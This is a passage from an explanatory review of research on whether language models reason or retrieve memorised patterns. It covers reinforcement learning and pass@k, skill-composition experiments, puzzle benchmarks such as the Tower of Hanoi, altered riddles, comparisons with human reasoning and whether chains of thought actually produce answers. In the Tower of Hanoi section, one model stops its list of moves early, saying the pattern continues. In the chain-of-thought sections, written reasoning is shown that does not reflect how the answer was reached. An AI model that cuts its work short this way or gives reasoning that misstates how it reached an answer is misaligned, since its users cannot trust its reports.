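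| | Problem A | Problem B | Average with 1 try | Average with 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that involve images. The trained models were well ahead with one try, in some cases by nearly 30 percentage points. With tens or hundreds of tries, the base models caught up and then passed them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version. The team concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model's existing solutions more likely and can make it lose others.

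Lucky guesses could explain some of this, since a model that tries hundreds of times may hit the right number by accident. The team therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 GSM8K problems in at least one but fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one chain was correct throughout. The pattern was similar on the programming tests, where a lucky guess is nearly impossible because a solution has to pass a set of checks.

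Yuan and colleagues reply that the choice of problems produced this result, because reinforcement learning can add little if a base model already solves nearly everything in a test within a few hundred tries. They measured pass@k on their own functions. As the number of tries grew, the gap between the models shrank on problems with one or two functions but widened on problems with more. On five nested functions, the model trained on pairs was about 4 percentage points ahead with one try and about 25 points ahead with 1,024. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disagrees with Yue and colleagues, and credits a curriculum, meaning a planned order of training problems.

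Both sides may be describing the same process. A model with a success rate of one in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of solving a problem in 1,024 tries, so a low pass@1024 does not prove that the model couldn't solve it. Making familiar steps more likely can also have a large effect when a problem needs several of them in a row. If a model takes each of three necessary steps 10% of the time, it gets through all three once in a thousand tries. If each rate rises to 90%, it succeeds 73% of the time, even though none of the steps is new.

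The result of Yue and colleagues is also weaker evidence for retrieval than it may seem, because it concerns where an ability comes from. A base model that solves a hard problem once in 256 tries may have combined its skills in a new way on that try. If so, pretrained models already do this, though rarely, and reinforcement learning makes them do it more often.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested a similar idea by trying to reproduce a reasoning model's behavior with a base model. They used the reasoning model's internal activity to sort the sentences in its chains of thought into 5 to 15 categories, which might include checking a result or setting a smaller goal. For each category, they found an adjustment to the base model's activity that made it write that kind of sentence. They then ran both models together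 as the base model worked on problems. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activity determined which adjustment to apply.

This combination closed about 76% of the gap between base models and models trained by reinforcement learning, though the team adjusted only about 5 to 12% of the tokens. One of the trained models was Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which had improved so much while almost never writing "wait". On GSM8K, the adjustments raised its base model's score from 69.5% to 95.5%, while the trained model scored 97.2%. With random adjustments, the base model did worse than with none.

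The method worked much less well on models trained by distillation (imitating a stronger model's written solutions), closing only about 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation changes the steps themselves, though they allow that their adjustments may have been less suited to distilled models. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, let models solve problems that their base models could not. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the adjustments closed only about 60% of the gap for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, so that model may have learned something else too.

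If they are right, this only partly supports the view that models retrieve. The steps are old, as that view predicts. But programs built from old functions differ in which functions they use and when, so a model that learns when to check, when to go back and when to set a smaller goal has learned part of what Chollet means by putting a program together.

### Where combining fails

Models are much less successful when they have to learn the skills from the prompt. Liu and colleagues gave 12 open models examples of two made-up notations. An asterisk before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", so "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash sign after two words means "swap the words", so "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad". The models then had to apply both rules at once, turning "* Rich Humble #" into "Proud Poor". The prompt usually also contained a few examples with both signs.

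Adding more examples of each separate skill hurt accuracy in most cases, though one would expect it to help. For Llama-13B, average accuracy over nine such tasks fell by 7.5% as the number of examples of each single skill rose from 2 to 30. The models tended to match the question to examples with a similar sign and then carry out only that one operation. Showing intermediate steps in the combined examples did not reliably help either. The models did better when the team rewrote each single-skill example as a longer solution with a step missing, which showed where the skill belonged.

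Many of the 12 models date from 2023, and the prompts shuffled the examples, so newer models may well do better. Like Yuan's model before it was trained on pairs, these models could carry out each part but often failed to identify that the problem required both.

Sometimes a model also has to find out how two skills fit together. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, trained small models by reinforcement learning on pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time, and tested them on problems that need both. One pair consisted of finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The test then asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as

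x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4

The first factors into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and the second into (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. Someone who has both skills still has to see that factors of polynomials can be used in the same way as factors of whole numbers.

Training greatly improved some of the separate skills. Accuracy on one kind of geometry problem rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. On problems that combined two skills, the gain was usually 6 points or less, and for the polynomial problems it was zero. Two pairs of skills gained more, 7.5 and 15 points, but most of the gain disappeared when the team replaced one skill in the pair with a similar one. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills combine only if they are closely related and the model has practiced both enough.

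The team also tested the models on problems that look familiar but need a different method. The trained models' accuracy mostly stayed near zero. On one set, about matrix rank, accuracy fell from 70% before training to 40% after, apparently because training had made the model more likely to use the usual method. Chollet's account predicts this kind of failure, in which a model applies the closest procedure it has learned.

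Differences in training may account for the apparent contradiction between OMEGA and the study by Yuan and colleagues. In OMEGA, Sun and colleagues rewarded their models only for using one skill at a time. When Yuan and colleagues did the same, their model also failed to combine functions. They suggest that OMEGA's models failed for the same reason, since rewards for single skills don't teach a model to combine them. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that practice on some of OMEGA's combinations would carry over to the rest. Combining those skills also takes more insight than applying one function to the output of another.

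Seeing examples of skills combined, even imperfect ones, may help a model learn to combine skills it already has. In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a model's own right and wrong attempts at a problem, and its comments on them, and rearranged them into texts in which the model tries, finds a mistake and tries again. Training on these texts at first left the model worse at the task than other kinds of preparation did, but after reinforcement learning it did better on harder versions of the task.

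### Following a plan and finding one

Models can sometimes combine skills they have only practised separately. *Skill Neologisms*, a 2026 study, adds new words to a model's vocabulary and trains each one separately to stand for a skill, without changing the model's weights. These words worked together at the first attempt, both on an artificial task and on Skill-Mix. *Reasoning with Neologisms*, a follow-up by Berthon and van der Schaar on string functions, found that skills learned this way also combined with skills the model already had. Ordinary further training made the model forget some of its old skills, which may be one reason training on single skills can make a model worse at combining them.

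In most of the successful tests, though, the prompt specifies what to combine. A Skill-Mix assignment lists the skills, and func_15(func_16(x)) also gives the order. Chollet's 2024 claim was about assembling a program when no stored one fits, and much of that work is deciding which pieces to use. He could say that Yuan's model had learned one more template, working from the innermost function outward, and was now retrieving it.

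Accepting that reply means conceding a lot, because a procedure that can apply any known skill to the output of any other is a general method for combining skills. If the 25 functions can be chained in any order, with repeats, there are 15,625 possible chains of three. The model solved over a quarter of those in the test without having practiced any chain of that length, and its weights did not change while it was answering. If this is retrieval, then people are also retrieving when they substitute one formula into another, since they learned how to do that at school, and the word would no longer distinguish models from people.

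The evidence better fits a narrower version of the skeptics' claim, that models can carry out a combination of skills but are poor at working out which combination a problem needs. The small models in OMEGA failed in this way on the polynomials. The Countdown result is some evidence against this narrower claim, because the model has to choose the operations itself, and practice with strings doubled its success. But the model still failed on 65% of the puzzles with only three numbers and on nearly all of those with four.

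The experiments that trained models on separate skills used models with about 8 billion weights or fewer, so their failures are weak evidence about the largest models. Their successes are stronger evidence, because a large model can probably learn whatever a small one can. The experiments leave open how well the largest models choose which skills to combine. Open problems in mathematics are a harder test of this, because nobody knows beforehand which skills a solution will need.

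## Whether failures on altered problems show retrieval, and whether people fail alike

The models in OMEGA mostly failed on problems that looked familiar but needed a different method, and further training sometimes made them worse. Citing failures like these, skeptics argue that a system that reasons works from a problem's structure, so its answers should not depend on details that don't affect that structure, such as the names in a word problem. Because language models' answers do depend on such details, the skeptics conclude that models respond to a problem's appearance and retrieve whatever usually goes with it.

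A tester can also change a problem's structure while keeping its appearance, as in the question about the nine-day week. This changes the right answer, and a model that retrieves will tend to give the old one.

The argument holds only if retrieval caused the failures, but a model can also fail because it makes an error in a long calculation, misreads a picture or stops writing too soon. The mistake is often the best clue to the cause. In the nine-day week problem, the answer "day 6" suggests that the model used the seven-day template, while "day 3" could have almost any cause. The argument also holds only if anything that reasons would pass the test. If irrelevant details change people's answers too, then either people do not reason or reasoning does not require what the skeptics say it does.

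### Changed rules and changed numbers

Wu and colleagues found that models did worse under changed rules but often beat chance. One of their tests was arithmetic in unusual number bases. In base nine, 8 + 5 is written 14, because thirteen is one nine and four ones. A model that answers 13 has used ordinary addition. But people have also practiced base ten far more than base nine, and would presumably do worse in base nine too, at least when hurried.

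*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), from Apple, kept the rules the same but turned GSM8K word problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Accuracy varied between versions of the same problem and tended to fall when the numbers changed. It fell much further when an irrelevant remark was added. For example, a problem about picking kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five.

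Failures on the kiwi problem, which includes a number the solution does not use, are better evidence of retrieval than failures on problems whose numbers were changed. A model with the right method may still make more mistakes when the numbers are awkward. School problems rarely include a number that isn't needed, so a model trained on them, like a child who has done enough worksheets, may learn to use every number it sees.

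### Apple's puzzles

A year later, some of the same researchers changed only the size of the problem. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that models did worse on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics exam, than on the 2024 one. People did better on the 2025 exam, which suggests that it was no harder. One explanation is contamination, meaning that the 2024 problems were in the training data. The team therefore used puzzles that it could make larger step by step and check with a program.

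The best known of them is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest, and moves the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

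In River Crossing, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of colored checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without long chains of thought, along with OpenAI's o3-mini. On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens.

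Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, and with ten disks it often made about 100 moves before its first mistake. But it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings, and could go wrong by the fourth crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. This is what the retrieval view predicts, since the failures followed unfamiliarity more closely than length. But River Crossing also takes some searching, whereas each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a fixed rule once a player knows the method.

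The team also put a solution algorithm in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same problem size. Mirzadeh thought this was the important result. In a message that Marcus published in Communications of the ACM, Mirzadeh wrote that the team was arguing that the models' process is "not logical and intelligent", not that people have no limits.

The result is weaker than it sounds because the models probably already knew the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, so a reminder could hardly help. Shojaee and colleagues answer that supplying an algorithm did not help with the less familiar checkers puzzle either. But that algorithm was a trial-and-error search that told the model to try every legal move and back up when stuck, so the model still had to do most of the work of finding a solution.

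### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection was plainly right: the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which is impossible. The team has since dropped those cases, but points out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, where a solution exists.

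Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi measured how much a model could write. A move takes about ten tokens, which gives these totals:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |

The list of moves for thirteen disks would exceed the 64,000-token limit, and the Apple team has removed everything above twelve. But the list for ten disks uses less than a sixth of that limit, and most models' accuracy had already collapsed before nine disks. Lawsen concedes this and argues that the models chose to stop early. One wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That would explain incomplete lists but not wrong moves near the beginning, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around the fortieth of 255.

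The collapse is too sharp to be explained by the same small risk of error on every move. Eight disks take about twice as many moves as seven, so with a constant risk, the success rate with eight would be roughly the square of the rate with seven. According to Marcus, Claude succeeded somewhat less than 80% of the time with seven disks. A rate of 80% would give 64% with eight, and even a rate of 50% would give 25%, but Claude almost never succeeded with eight. Its first mistake also sometimes came earlier with twelve disks than with ten, whereas a constant risk would put it in about the same place. So the size of the puzzle changed how the model worked, besides giving it more chances to slip.

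Random choice of tokens did not cause the collapse either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token, it collapsed at eight disks. With the usual random choice, it still solved 18% of eight-disk puzzles.

In the last experiment, Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models had the method, but not that they worked it out, because programs for this puzzle are common on the web. Someone who thinks models retrieve can say that they retrieved the program and then could not carry out its steps themselves. The puzzle is therefore a poor test of whether models retrieve. It is a better test of whether a system can apply an algorithm dependably, which is what Linzen cares about.

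Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that "Modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue" and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. The magazine gives no measurements to support his claim. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) returned to the Tower of Hanoi and eight other puzzles, but the models it tested include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2, which are older than GPT-5.5 and so cannot test his claim. The claim is still plausible, because three of the ten models that had to follow 1,000 swaps of rooms got all five documents right, and 1,000 swaps is about as long a task as a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi.

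Kambhampati would expect such progress. He says the Apple team found the models' "inference horizon", the number of steps their training lets them follow, and that newer models have extended it, though unevenly. He thinks the newer models probably improved through more examples and better rewards, without learning the underlying algorithm. If the horizon keeps extending, it will be hard to tell whether he is right or whether the models have the algorithm and are getting more reliable at using it. Distinguishing the two would require finding an abrupt limit in the newest models, at the problem size their training examples happened to reach.

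### A small model trained on letters

Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI knows exactly what Claude and o3-mini were trained on. Researchers at Arizona State University avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) by training a tiny model from scratch on strings of letters. In a simplified example from the programmer Sean Goedecke's *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, one instruction replaces each letter with the next in the alphabet, so A B C D becomes B C D E. Giving the instruction twice produces C D E F, and the model learns to write the intermediate string, B C D E, as its chain of thought.

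The model did well on combinations of instructions like those in its training data. When given a new combination of two familiar instructions, it tended to carry out a similar combination it had seen in training. Retrieval should produce this kind of mistake. The model's accuracy also dropped when the chain was slightly longer than in training, or when the prompt contained a meaningless extra symbol. A little more training fixed each problem, but only for the pattern in that training. The researchers concluded that what looks like structured reasoning can be a mirage.

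Goedecke thinks this proves little about real reasoning models. His best objection is that the model was tiny, with about 600,000 weights, and he doubts that models below a certain size can reason at all. Llama-3.1-8B, which has more than 13,000 times as many weights, learned to combine string functions in ways it had never practiced, provided it had been rewarded for combining other functions. The mirage study shows that a network can produce chains of thought by copying familiar sequences, but not that large models do so.

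He also says that reasoning needs human language, because a reasoner has to be able to write "wait" and try something else. That is less convincing, because Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B became very good at mathematics while hardly ever writing "wait" or anything like it.

Goedecke more usefully distinguishes reasoning, where the solver has to choose between approaches, from computation, where the solver follows a set procedure. By this standard the letter strings are computation, and so is the Tower of Hanoi for anyone who knows the method. His main complaint, though, is that such papers compare models with an ideal reasoner who does not exist. People also rely on templates, get distracted by irrelevant details and give up on hard problems.

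### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues tested newer models and people on the same questions. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one original riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, and the solver has to explain how one egg can still be in the basket. The answer is that the last person took the basket with the egg in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left over.

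Nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models invented a trick where none was needed. The team also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This pattern is strong evidence that the models were often retrieving, because slips and output limits would not produce it.

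Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost verbatim, but on the altered versions Claude's score fell by 63 percentage points and Gemini's by only 10. A model can evidently have a riddle memorized and still detect that a version of it has been changed.

The conditions also favored retrieval. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models with extended reasoning switched off and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, while the people had paper and as much time as they wanted. For someone like Lambert, who locates reasoning in the written steps, the experiment left out the part of the model that reasons. It shows how these models answer without extended reasoning, but not how many of the invented tricks would remain with it switched on.

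The comparison on the original riddles is not quite fair, because the team discarded answers from people who already knew a riddle, while the models had seen many of them before. The altered riddles do not have this problem. On those, people looked for a trick in only 11.6% of their answers, against 49.7% for the models, so people and models did differ on these questions.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

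Some failures of current models have little to do with a misleading resemblance to a familiar problem. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in groups of four close variants. They tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The average for these five fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every repeated try.

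That drop alone does not show that rewording confused the models. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all four answers right only about 89% of the time, even if the four questions are identical. When the researchers gave credit for a success on any of several tries, the best five models scored 100%, so they had the abilities that the exam requires but did not use them every time.

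Two features of the exam also limit its use as evidence in the dispute. Each group started from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once, so the exam overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from questions about what a picture shows. Longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text, as one would expect if the model had misperceived the picture, and misperceiving a picture is not evidence of retrieving a memorized answer.

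The failures are also becoming rarer. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the previous six months. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was consistently right on 92.4% of the groups.

Marcus, in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, sees no such trend. He cites a 2026 review from Caltech and Stanford that sorts published failures into types, and says it found problems in every area it covered, even in models sold as reasoning systems. Because such a review collects only failures, it can show the ways models fail but not how often current models do. It also includes slips and misperceptions along with false resemblances, and only false resemblances are good evidence of retrieval.

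### How people do on the same kind of test

Marcus acknowledged in Communications of the ACM that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which weakens the Apple team's case. He replied that people invented computers because of such limits, and that an artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. He added that people fail for lack of memory, which does not excuse a computer's failure. This is a fair standard for a product, but failing to meet it does not show that a model isn't reasoning, because a person who loses track at the fortieth move was still reasoning until then.

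Psychologists have known since the 1960s that the subject of a problem affects how well people reason about it. In a task devised by Peter Wason, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Most people choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

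Now suppose the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. Most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The two problems have the same logical structure. If solving one version of a problem but failing another showed that a system cannot reason, it would also show that most people cannot reason.

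People who know a rule don't always apply it either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) cites Lupyan's earlier finding that people who can correctly state the rule for even numbers often mistake 798 for an odd number, and that many who get it right still say 798 is "less even" than 400.

In their own experiment, people and models answered the same questions about everyday situations. In a typical question, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the choice is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The 433 questions were of 11 kinds, and each had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The 142 people averaged 71%. The 46 models' scores varied widely. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B did about as well as the people, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%.

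The same questions were also hard for both people and models. Gemma 4 12B, a smaller model that scored only 61%, matched people most closely. Across the 11 kinds of question, each asked in two formats, its results had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both did better on questions about compass directions when the landmark was a distant city than when it was a painting, although neither landmark moves when a person turns around.

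Changing a single word could greatly change how many people answered correctly. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said the coffee would get colder. Fewer than 1% gave the correct answer when the coffee was replaced with stew.

Carelessness does not explain this. When people in a second group missed a question, Studdiford and Lupyan asked it again later in the session. These people tended to repeat their mistakes, and some wrote out justifications for them. But some of the answers may not be mistakes in reasoning, because a reader of a three-sentence story expects every sentence to matter and may assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew. The altered riddles have a similar problem, because "How is this possible?" suggests that something needs explaining. People mostly resisted that suggestion but accepted the one in the stew story,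 so neither study alone shows how easily people are misled.

### What made the models humanlike

Studdiford and Lupyan could switch off parts of the models to see which ones produce these answers, which nobody can do with a person's brain. They looked at attention heads, the components that gather information from other tokens, and sorted them by what they respond to. They ran a model on a sentence such as "The painting is North of Ali" and replaced the activity of one head with its activity on a slightly different sentence. If the answer shifted when the replacement came from a sentence about a mountain, the head was carrying content, which should not affect the answer here. A head was carrying the abstract relation, which should affect the answer, if the shift occurred when the replacement came from a sentence with "South".

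The models had both kinds of heads. Switching off the content heads quickly made Gemma 4 12B's answers less like people's. Switching off the abstract heads affected this resemblance less than switching off random heads did. Both results held on average across the 15 models the two researchers examined in this way. They conclude that these models resemble people *because* the models match patterns.

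This is good evidence about the models but weaker evidence about people, because two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons. Part of the result was also to be expected, because people's answers varied with the content of the questions, and removing the attention heads that make a model's answers vary with content was likely to make those answers less like people's.

The evidence that people and models share a mechanism is also limited because it comes from the weaker models, while the dispute is mostly about the stronger ones. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate than people and less like them, since they avoided many of the mistakes that people make. Studdiford and Lupyan could not examine the inner workings of the leading models to find out why. They suspect, perhaps rightly, that better training has taught these models to form abstractions that suit the task, and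 that the models still match patterns as much as ever.

### Pattern matching as a kind of reasoning

Studdiford and Lupyan take a third position in the dispute. Skeptics say that models match patterns and therefore do not reason, and their opponents usually answer that models do more than match patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people also reason by matching patterns most of the time, and that this is not a poor substitute for something better. Whether a dropped glass breaks depends on the glass, the floor and the height, so someone who ignored these particulars in favor of an abstract rule would often be wrong. On their account, people find logic and arithmetic hard because those subjects require them to ignore content that is normally useful.

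If this is right, a model's sensitivity to content cannot show that it does not reason, and the general argument from altered problems fails. Researchers can still compare particular failures with those of people. People mostly avoid the mistake of models that insist on a trick in a riddle without one, but almost everyone expects the stew to get warmer, as some models do.

The third view weakens Chollet's position less. He already accepts that people mostly retrieve, and he would expect them to do so in a situation as familiar as soup on a stove. His claim was about cases where nothing stored fits, and an experiment on everyday scenes cannot show that people also match patterns in those cases.

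Another, more direct reply is that people can stop, recall a rule and check their answer against it. Someone who has called 798 odd can look at the last digit and correct the mistake. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can step back and see that they were wrong. But this separates people from models only if people do it fairly reliably and models can't do it.

Neither is clearly true. Some people in the experiment used their second chance to defend the wrong answer. When people do follow rules dependably, they often have help, such as a diagram or a sum worked out on paper. The models of 2025 did badly at this kind of checking, making illegal moves even when the prompt contained the algorithm. But DeepSeek-R1, which writes long chains of thought, beat people on the everyday questions by 19 percentage points. Its written steps may help it the way paper helps a person, if its answers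 depend on them.

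## Whether the written steps produce the answer

The claim that the written steps produce the answer can mean several things. The weakest version is that writing some text before answering makes the model more accurate. A stronger version is that the content of the text matters. If so, a model that writes "100 = 11 × 9 + 1, so day 5" when working on the nine-day week would have answered "day 6" if its text had given a remainder of 2. A third version is that the text is faithful and leaves out nothing important that led to the answer.

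Any of these can be true without the others. A model might benefit from extra tokens regardless of their content. Or it might use the remainder it wrote down but never mention that the user had suggested day 5. For the chain of thought to count as the reasoning, its content has to affect the answer. It does not have to be completely faithful, since a person can work through an argument properly without reporting everything that influenced them.

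### Dots in place of steps

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, replaced the written steps with rows of dots. They trained a small four-layer transformer with 34 million weights on a puzzle called 3SUM. The task is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because their first digits (1 + 7 + 2) and their second digits (0 + 3 + 7) each add up to 10, which counts as 0 when the carry is ignored.

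Given twelve three-digit numbers, a model that had to answer immediately was right 66% of the time, which is close to guessing, while one that first produced a row of dots was always right.

The dots contain no information, but the network calculates at every position in the text, whatever the token. At each dot it can add one pair of numbers, and the next layer can check whether the list contains a number that completes the pair. The answer then depends only on whether any dot has a match. When the researchers let the last layer use only 60% of the dots, accuracy was still 98%, and it fell further as they removed more.

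This worked only under special conditions. Half of the training examples had to spell out the sums of the pairs. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without dots. Other models were trained on chains of thought in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they usually do when people work through a problem. In eight of nine runs, these models did not learn to use the dots.

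Dots also have a limit that no training can remove. They let the network do more calculations in parallel, such as the sums of the pairs, which do not depend on one another. But they add no depth, because no result goes back in at the first layer. A transformer with dots therefore stays within the class TC⁰. If the usual conjecture is right, dots cannot replace the written orders in the five-cups problem for lists of arbitrary length.

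Pfau and colleagues noted that the commercial models of 2023 gained nothing from dots on ordinary questions. Larger models now gain a little. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 dots raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 21.1% to 24.1% on a task of adding two facts. On the same task, 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2 from 27.3% to 35.6%. The extra tokens helped only when they came after the question. This makes sense if the model uses them for calculation, since it cannot start on a question it has not yet read.

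So extra tokens can help even if they mean nothing. But the gains in large models are small compared with those Wei and colleagues got from real chains of thought, although the tasks differ.

### Search records from the wrong maze

Kambhampati's group asked whether a chain of thought that looks meaningful has to be about the problem at hand. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 cells. A standard algorithm, A*, solves such mazes by keeping a list of cells to explore. Each cell's score is the number of steps from the start plus what the distance to the goal would be if there were no walls, so a cell 4 steps from the start and 7 from the goal scores 11. A* repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score, crosses it off and adds its free neighbors to the list, until it reaches the goal.

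The researchers recorded every operation of the algorithm and used these records as chains of thought. Each line has an exact meaning, so a program can check whether a record is a valid search of the maze, which nobody can do for pages of ordinary English.

They trained models with about 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned to write the correct search and then the path. Others trained on shuffled records, in which each maze kept its correct path but came with the search from an unrelated maze. The table shows how often the models found a valid path. The models in the first column had trained on mazes without loops, and those in the other two on mazes with randomly placed walls. None had trained on cave-like mazes.

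| Text before the path in training | Mazes without loops | Random walls | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – | – |
| Correct search | 79.9% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Search of another maze | 83.3% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on shuffled records never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given, yet they did at least as well as the others in all three columns. Their text evidently helped, since the model without any text solved only 10%, but it did not help by describing the maze.

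Even the models trained on correct searches sometimes reached a right answer after an invalid search. The search was invalid for 2.3% of right answers on mazes without loops, 18.9% on mazes with random walls, and almost half in a separate test with longer searches than the model was trained on. Reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on the path, did not reliably fix this. On mazes with random walls, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered the share of right answers with a valid search from 81.1% to 43.4%.

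The group's explanation is that the text has to be consistent but need not be correct. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when the group shuffled only some of the records, and recovered when it shuffled all of them. The irrelevant search may also help partly as the dots do, by giving the network more positions at which to calculate.

The figures for invalid searches are less striking than they look, because the checking program rejects a whole record, often thousands of tokens long, for a single bad line. The most common fault was a formatting error, and a record with one such error may still contain nearly everything the model needed.

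A more serious problem is that these small models were trained only on mazes. The team also tried the three kinds of training on Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, using 50,000 mazes without loops and searches written in English. All three versions scored at least 98% on new mazes of the same kind. On mazes with long corridors, the model trained on paths alone scored 78.2%, the one trained on correct searches 99.3%, and the one trained on shuffled searches 76.6%. On cave-like mazes, they scored 61.5%, 53.4% and 38.1%, respectively.

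The shuffled searches were worse than no search on four of the five kinds of maze, and the correct searches clearly helped in the long corridors. For this model, the meaning of the text mattered, at least on mazes fairly close to the ones it had practiced. After training on correct searches, every right answer it gave on those mazes came with a valid search. Valmeekam and colleagues nevertheless call these results largely consistent with the earlier ones.

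The small maze models did at least as well with scrambled steps. This is evidence against Lambert's view that models reason through what they write, but the pretrained model's result is not. Quanta Magazine reports that all the researchers it interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially on smaller open models, may not apply to the newest products.

The same group also tested whether a longer chain of thought means more thinking. Models wrote more when the search was harder on mazes like those in training, but not on other kinds of maze. On empty grids, which A* solves with almost no search, a model trained on complex mazes solved 5 of 100 problems and often wrote until it reached its length limit.

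### The case against calling the tokens thoughts

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues from such results that calling a model's intermediate text "thoughts" is wishful, has little evidence behind it and makes people trust wrong answers. In an experiment by some of the same researchers, people who could not check an answer themselves trusted it more when they saw the model's reasoning, whether or not the answer was right.

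The paper's claim is narrower than its title. It says chains of thought can have a meaning people can read, but "don't necessarily have to". When they do, it may be because the training data contained similar explanations. The group also exempts requests that a model sends to other software, such as a calculator, because the software must be able to process them.

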